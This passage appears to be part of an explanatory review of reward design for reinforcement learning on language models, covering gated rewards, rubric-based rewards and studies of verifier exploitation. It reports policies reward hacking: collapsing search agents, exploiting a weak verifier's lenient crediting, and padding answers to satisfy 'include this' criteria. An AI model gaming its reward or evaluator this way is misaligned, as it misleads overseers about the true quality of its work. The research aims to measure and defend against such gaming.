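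In the brevity test, the gated Qwen3-4B policy solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% for training on correctness alone, and its responses were 44% shorter. In a programming test that rewarded fast code, the gated policy solved about as many problems as correctness-only training (59.5% compared with 59.3%), and its programs took 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486. Adding the two rewards together reduced the share solved to 35.0%, because the policy wrote fast but incorrect programs.

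Keeping answers short reduced accuracy more for Llama models, which had to answer in under 128 tokens to earn the secondary reward. Gating lowered single-attempt accuracy from 76.6% to 65.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and to 62.7% for the 8-billion one. The constraint method, which had failed badly on Qwen, also stayed above 60% on both Llama models.

Short, wrong answers can become more common under gating even though they earn no reward. They made up 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. Presumably, the policy learned to be brief on problems it could solve, and this brevity generalized to problems it couldn't.

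Gating requires a primary reward. If the developer doesn't know which to choose, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least. They reason that shortcuts, such as always giving a negative answer, look very different from anything the starting model writes. In their Qwen experiments, the secondary rewards moved the policy 3 to 23 times as far as correctness did. But they caution that small movement doesn't prove that a reward matches what people want.

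### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), a practitioner, describes a similar failure outside these controlled tests in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for matching the reference answer and one for using words from the retrieved passages, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed search commands.

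At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference 26.8% of the time. By step 1000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had dropped to 19.9%. At step 1302, training collapsed as responses ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1416. The book's text says reward and accuracy split at step 1302, but its own figures show that accuracy had already fallen by step 1000.

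Verma's solution was a smooth gate. If $F$ is the answer's score from 0 to 1, the new reward is

$$F + F\,\sigma(F) \times (\text{grounding} - \text{penalties})$$

where grounding is the score for using the retrieved passages. A completely wrong answer gets nothing for grounding, a fully correct one gets 73% of the grounding score, and a partly correct one gets something in between. The formula also multiplies the penalties by the gate, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer pays nothing for pointless searches.

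Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but later comparisons make its role less clear. An agent trained with an ungated sum did worse than the gated one but didn't collapse. Another agent, trained only on the answer score, searched far too much and collapsed. The secondary rewards therefore seem to have helped keep training stable, even though an ungated sum of them had failed earlier.

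These results come from one person's own runs. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Verma also warns that a gate is useless on tasks where almost every answer is wrong, because it rarely opens.

### Which rule suits human fine-grained labels?

No experiment here compares adaptive weights with gating. Yuan and colleagues tested their method against fixed weights and two simpler ways of adjusting them. Li and colleagues tested gating against the rules described above and against Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some rewards. The models had between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, and most of the rewards came from programs that checked answers or counted tokens.

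A gate is harder to apply to human judgments of long answers. A maths answer is right or wrong, but a page about the tides can have nine true sentences and one false one. A strict gate on accuracy would give that page no reward for completeness, and a lenient one would let it pass despite the false sentence. Accuracy also isn't always the obvious choice of primary objective, since relevance and completeness matter too and conflict with each other, as they did in the 2023 question-answering experiment. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary objectives to future work.

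Even with accuracy as the gate, the formula still adds relevance and completeness together, so an accurate answer could gain more from extra background than it loses by going off topic. Adaptive weights don't require a primary objective, but they do need scores on comparable scales. The 2023 completeness model's output has no fixed range, so its scores would have to be rescaled first.

Both remedies also depend on the scores being right. If the accuracy model scores a confident falsehood as accurate, the gate lets the answer receive its secondary rewards as well. With adaptive weights, the same mistake raises the average accuracy score, which tends to lower the weight on accuracy.

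## Can a policy game detailed written criteria?

Developers can get fine-grained feedback without having people mark the errors in every response. They write a rubric, or have a language model write it, that lists what a good answer to a prompt needs and gives each criterion a weight. Another model, called the verifier, then decides whether a response meets each criterion.

Sparrow learned to apply its written rules from more than 14,000 conversations that people had annotated. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI instead had a model give feedback based on general principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes such principles, which apply to every prompt, from rubrics written for a single prompt.

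Let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier decides that criterion $k$ holds for a response and 0 if not. Criteria that describe something good have a positive weight $w_k$, and those that describe a fault have a negative one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

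A response earns the weight of every good feature it has and every fault it avoids, and dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the two answers about the tides from the first section:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the bulge facing the Moon | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the bulge on the far side | 5 | Yes | No |
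| States that the Sun also affects the tides | 2 | No | No |
| Contains a false statement | −3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.67 | 0.53 |

This reward is the sum of components that change from prompt to prompt. Response B loses no points for its paragraph on tidal power stations, because no criterion covers irrelevance.

### Rules for safe answers

OpenAI tested an early version of this idea on safety. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and to answer harmless ones. Human ratings had taught models some odd habits. For example, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

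The team broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each statement was true of a response. They added a weighted sum of these probabilities, and of a few combinations of them, to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They fitted the weights so that the total ranked artificial examples in the order their rules required. They labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the prompts for the language model that judged the statements.

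In the single-score control, human safety ratings went into the reward model's own training data. People then judged the trained policies:

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings in the reward model | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Separate rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

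The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a policy needs to do well on both. The policy trained with rules clearly beat the single-score control because it refused far fewer harmless requests, though it was slightly less safe. Its lead over the helpfulness-only policy is 1.3 points, not much more than the margin of error for either score. But only 70 of the prompts in this evaluation called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, one automatic safety tool passed 95.9% of answers from the policy trained with rules and 73.7% from the helpfulness-only policy.

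The method also depended on an accurate verifier. On the hand-labeled responses, the smallest model Mu and colleagues tried as a verifier was right 44% of the time, and the largest was right 94%.

### A rubric for every prompt

Fixed rules suit refusals, but each question about medicine or science needs different facts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 such questions, usually working from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Its rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first.

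The team at Scale AI, which supplies training data, used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It tested the policies on OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with rubrics written by physicians. For the controls, the same kind of judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

| HealthBench score after training | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
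| One overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One overall rating, judge sees a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped in both columns. A reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric written without a reference answer. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as the best model-written ones, at 34.8%.

In the rubric row, the judge read the criteria but gave one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues also tried checking each criterion and adding up the weights, which did slightly worse. The gain therefore came from telling the judge what to look for, and the policy didn't need a separate score for each criterion. Zhang and colleagues' attribute labels likewise helped without becoming separate rewards.

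HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it favours policies that have learned to satisfy rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the improvement over a plain overall rating was at most 7% of the control's score.

Policies scored 37.2% whether or not the rubrics included criteria for common mistakes, which the team calls "pitfalls". Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make. Some pitfalls also penalise omissions, so they work like criteria that reward an answer for including something. The one in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, penalises an answer that doesn't mention the risks of correcting too fast.

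Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, make a similar case for lists of requirements tailored to each instruction. They wanted every item to be objective and cover one aspect of quality, because mistakenly rewarding a bad response often does more harm in training than failing to reward a good one. The checklists improved on both counts when the model writing them saw candidate responses. But in early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, which Viswanathan and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking.

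### When the verifier makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied this kind of gaming systematically. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with automatically written rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini had also supplied the rewards for Gunjal and colleagues. It is much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers choose weak verifiers.

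A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same responses with the same rubrics but took no part in training. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by giving credit where the panel didn't.

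To measure what training adds, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, which the verifier accepts at one checkpoint but rejected at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. With $N_k = 1$ for a newly credited criterion and $J_k = 1$ if all three panel models reject it, the exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. If new credits have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 8 of it, the rate is 40%. Criteria that divide the panel don't count as exploitation.

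| | Weak verifier, start → end of training | Strong verifier, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the strong verifier, the rate showed no upward trend. With the weak verifier, it also rose by about 25 points in medicine when the team trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise because genuine improvements become rarer. But other measurements show that the policy stopped improving. With the weak verifier in medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's own reward kept rising. On HealthBench, the same policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, still above where it started. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

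The 15–21% exploitation that remains with the strong verifier is harder to interpret, because some of it may be the panel's mistake. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on a separate set of graded answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the verifier had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds of mistake. The descriptions leave out the subject matter, so the examples here are invented:

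| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Explains the bulges on both sides of the Earth | Explains only the bulge facing the Moon |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that the Moon's pull is weaker on the far side | Says only that a second bulge forms there |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | States that the highest tides come at new and full moon | Says that tides vary with the Moon's phases |

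The verifier's instructions already required a response to meet every part of a multi-part criterion to get credit for it. Splitting such criteria into single requirements, as Viswanathan and colleagues recommend, should make the first mistake harder to make, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more opportunities to exploit the same kinds of error rather than new kinds.

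### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive models at every checkpoint isn't practical for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compare how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

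Here $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write answers like those written with the rubric, but without seeing it. The check works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel when shown the rubric, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak verifier reached without it.

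With the weak verifier, $\Delta$ stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could have stopped training when $\Delta$ stopped improving. But $\Delta$ can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because the answers it uses for comparison follow the same rubric.

### When the rubric leaves too much out

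A verifier that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing answers from the policy trained in medicine with the strong verifier to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

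They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and all three models agreed on the direction of the changes in completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The overall rating fell about twice as far with the weak verifier as with the strong one, so better verification helped but didn't solve the problem. The strong verifier did much less damage in science, but judges without the rubric still preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time.

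The likely cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the verifier had to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, made up 8.6%. Listing facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

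During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the reward and the second subtracts less than 0.2. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted qualities, although these rubrics gave most of the declining qualities a small weight rather than omitting them.

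Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. This affects the ratings in the table above, because the judges rated factual correctness by the number of errors. A longer answer gets a lower rating even if it is just as accurate sentence by sentence, although its readers still see more false statements.

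Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain the policy with more balanced rubrics, which would show whether the imbalance caused the decline, and they ran each setup only once. Their HealthBench results fit the explanation, however. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, and the conflict was milder there. Excluding ties, judges using the HealthBench rubrics preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original on 57%.

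That result also makes HealthBench gains harder to trust, because the same policy's HealthBench score had risen from 21.4% to 31.6% during training. Gunjal and colleagues measured most of their improvement on this benchmark, and they don't report an overall comparison made without rubrics, which could rule out a similar conflict.

### An overall judgment exposes the problem

In Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiment, training on overall preferences made answers less relevant, and separate scores revealed the decline. In this experiment, by contrast, the policy did well on dozens of detailed criteria, but an overall judgment revealed that its answers had become worse. Detailed criteria make the failures they describe easier to see, but like a single score, they can hide others.

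The judges' prompt guided their overall judgment, though. It listed the five qualities in the table, with instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. Without those instructions, the judges might have scored the longer answers more favorably, as raters and reward models often do. No people compared the two sets of answers, so it is unknown how many patients or doctors would have agreed with the judges.

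### Dropping criteria at random

One response is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. All responses to a prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The idea is that a policy can't rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat summary, if that criterion is often missing.

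Dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria doesn't change which responses come out ahead on average, before GRPO's normalisation. It does make some leads less reliable. If the method drops each criterion independently, the variance it adds to response $i$'s advantage is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the response's result on criterion $k$ and the group's average. Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and only 1.2 for the second. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as a proven mechanism.

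They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade answers to new questions. The table shows the scores Claude gave. "Late" is the average over training steps 400 to 600.

| Model, subject | No dropout, best | No dropout, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
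| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually slowed the decline and raised the late scores, but every late score with dropout was still below the best score that ordinary training had reached earlier. A developer who can tell when quality peaks, perhaps from occasional checks with a stronger judge, would do better to stop training at that point.

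The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2, as in the table. The second scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Most other results come from a single run. The science gains for the 8B model are larger and so more convincing.

A variant, Block Dropout, removes similar criteria together. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, independent dropout removes the request completely only 25% of the time, while dropping them together removes it 50% of the time. Block Dropout raised the 8B model's late scores by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. The team reports gains at every size, but the gain for the 4B medical model depends on comparing the second run of each method. In the first runs,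 ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which the responses in a group differed most. This scored 27.0 on the 8B medical task, below the 28.2 from ordinary training. The result isn't direct evidence against Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights, which use other signals.

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The stronger judge in these tests also graded with rubrics, so the results don't show whether dropout would prevent the kind of decline that Mahmoud's judges noticed without a rubric.

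### Asking for evidence

Another defense is to make the verifier check that the answer contains the required content. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, a tube that holds an artery open, and whether this varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ by region, but the verifier gave it credit for asking.

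To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything in each one that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. If GPT-5.5 really did delete all the required content, the two verifiers responded to its absence much less than they should have.

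MetaRubric asks the verifier for three scores from 0 to 1 on each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. An answer that states the wrong sample size might get 1 for containing a sample size but 0 for satisfying the criterion, so it scores 0. On most tasks, a small language model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, and the policy gets a higher reward when the response contains the facts needed to answer them.

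Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and several other training algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. The HealthBench column gives accuracy on HealthBench's hardest prompts.

| Model | Test | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
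| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beats ordinary GRPO in every row, by as much as 20 points. But Dr. GRPO gets most or all of that improvement without changing the rubric, and MetaRubric's scores range from 0.3 points lower to 1.8 points higher than Dr. GRPO's. With only one training run per setup, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

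### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every habit a policy will develop, so MetaRubric revises its rubrics between stages of training. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, without letting a minor requirement outweigh a major one. It also rewrites vague criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". On HealthBench, it changed 45% of the criteria at least once.

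Keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score by 3.2 points, while removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2, so updating the rubric appears to matter more than the checks. However, a new model trained on the finished rubric scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the benefit comes from matching the rubric to the policy's mistakes as they change, though a single run can't establish this.

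Shan and Shao warn that when a policy and its rubric develop together, they can form a feedback loop that pulls the criteria away from their original purpose. For instance, a verifier that scores vague reassurance highly could approve a rubric revision that requires more of it. MetaRubric guards against drift by accepting a revision only if it improves agreement with a panel of judges on separate responses and a further review finds that the original requirement hasn't changed.

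The second safeguard also prevents the rewrites from adding a quality that the original rubric left out. Other methods do add criteria. Yang and colleagues describe one that appends penalties that someone has to write for known failures, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite another that finds new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. Mahmoud's team tested neither approach but lists both as next steps.

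MetaRubric partly makes up for criteria missing from its rubric by multiplying the rubric reward by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and conciseness. An answer with $Q = 0$ loses half its reward, however many criteria it meets. The multiplier's effect is unknown because Fan and Yoon kept it in every version of MetaRubric they tested. It seems a sensible remedy, though, since relevance and conciseness are two of the qualities that declined in Mahmoud's experiment.
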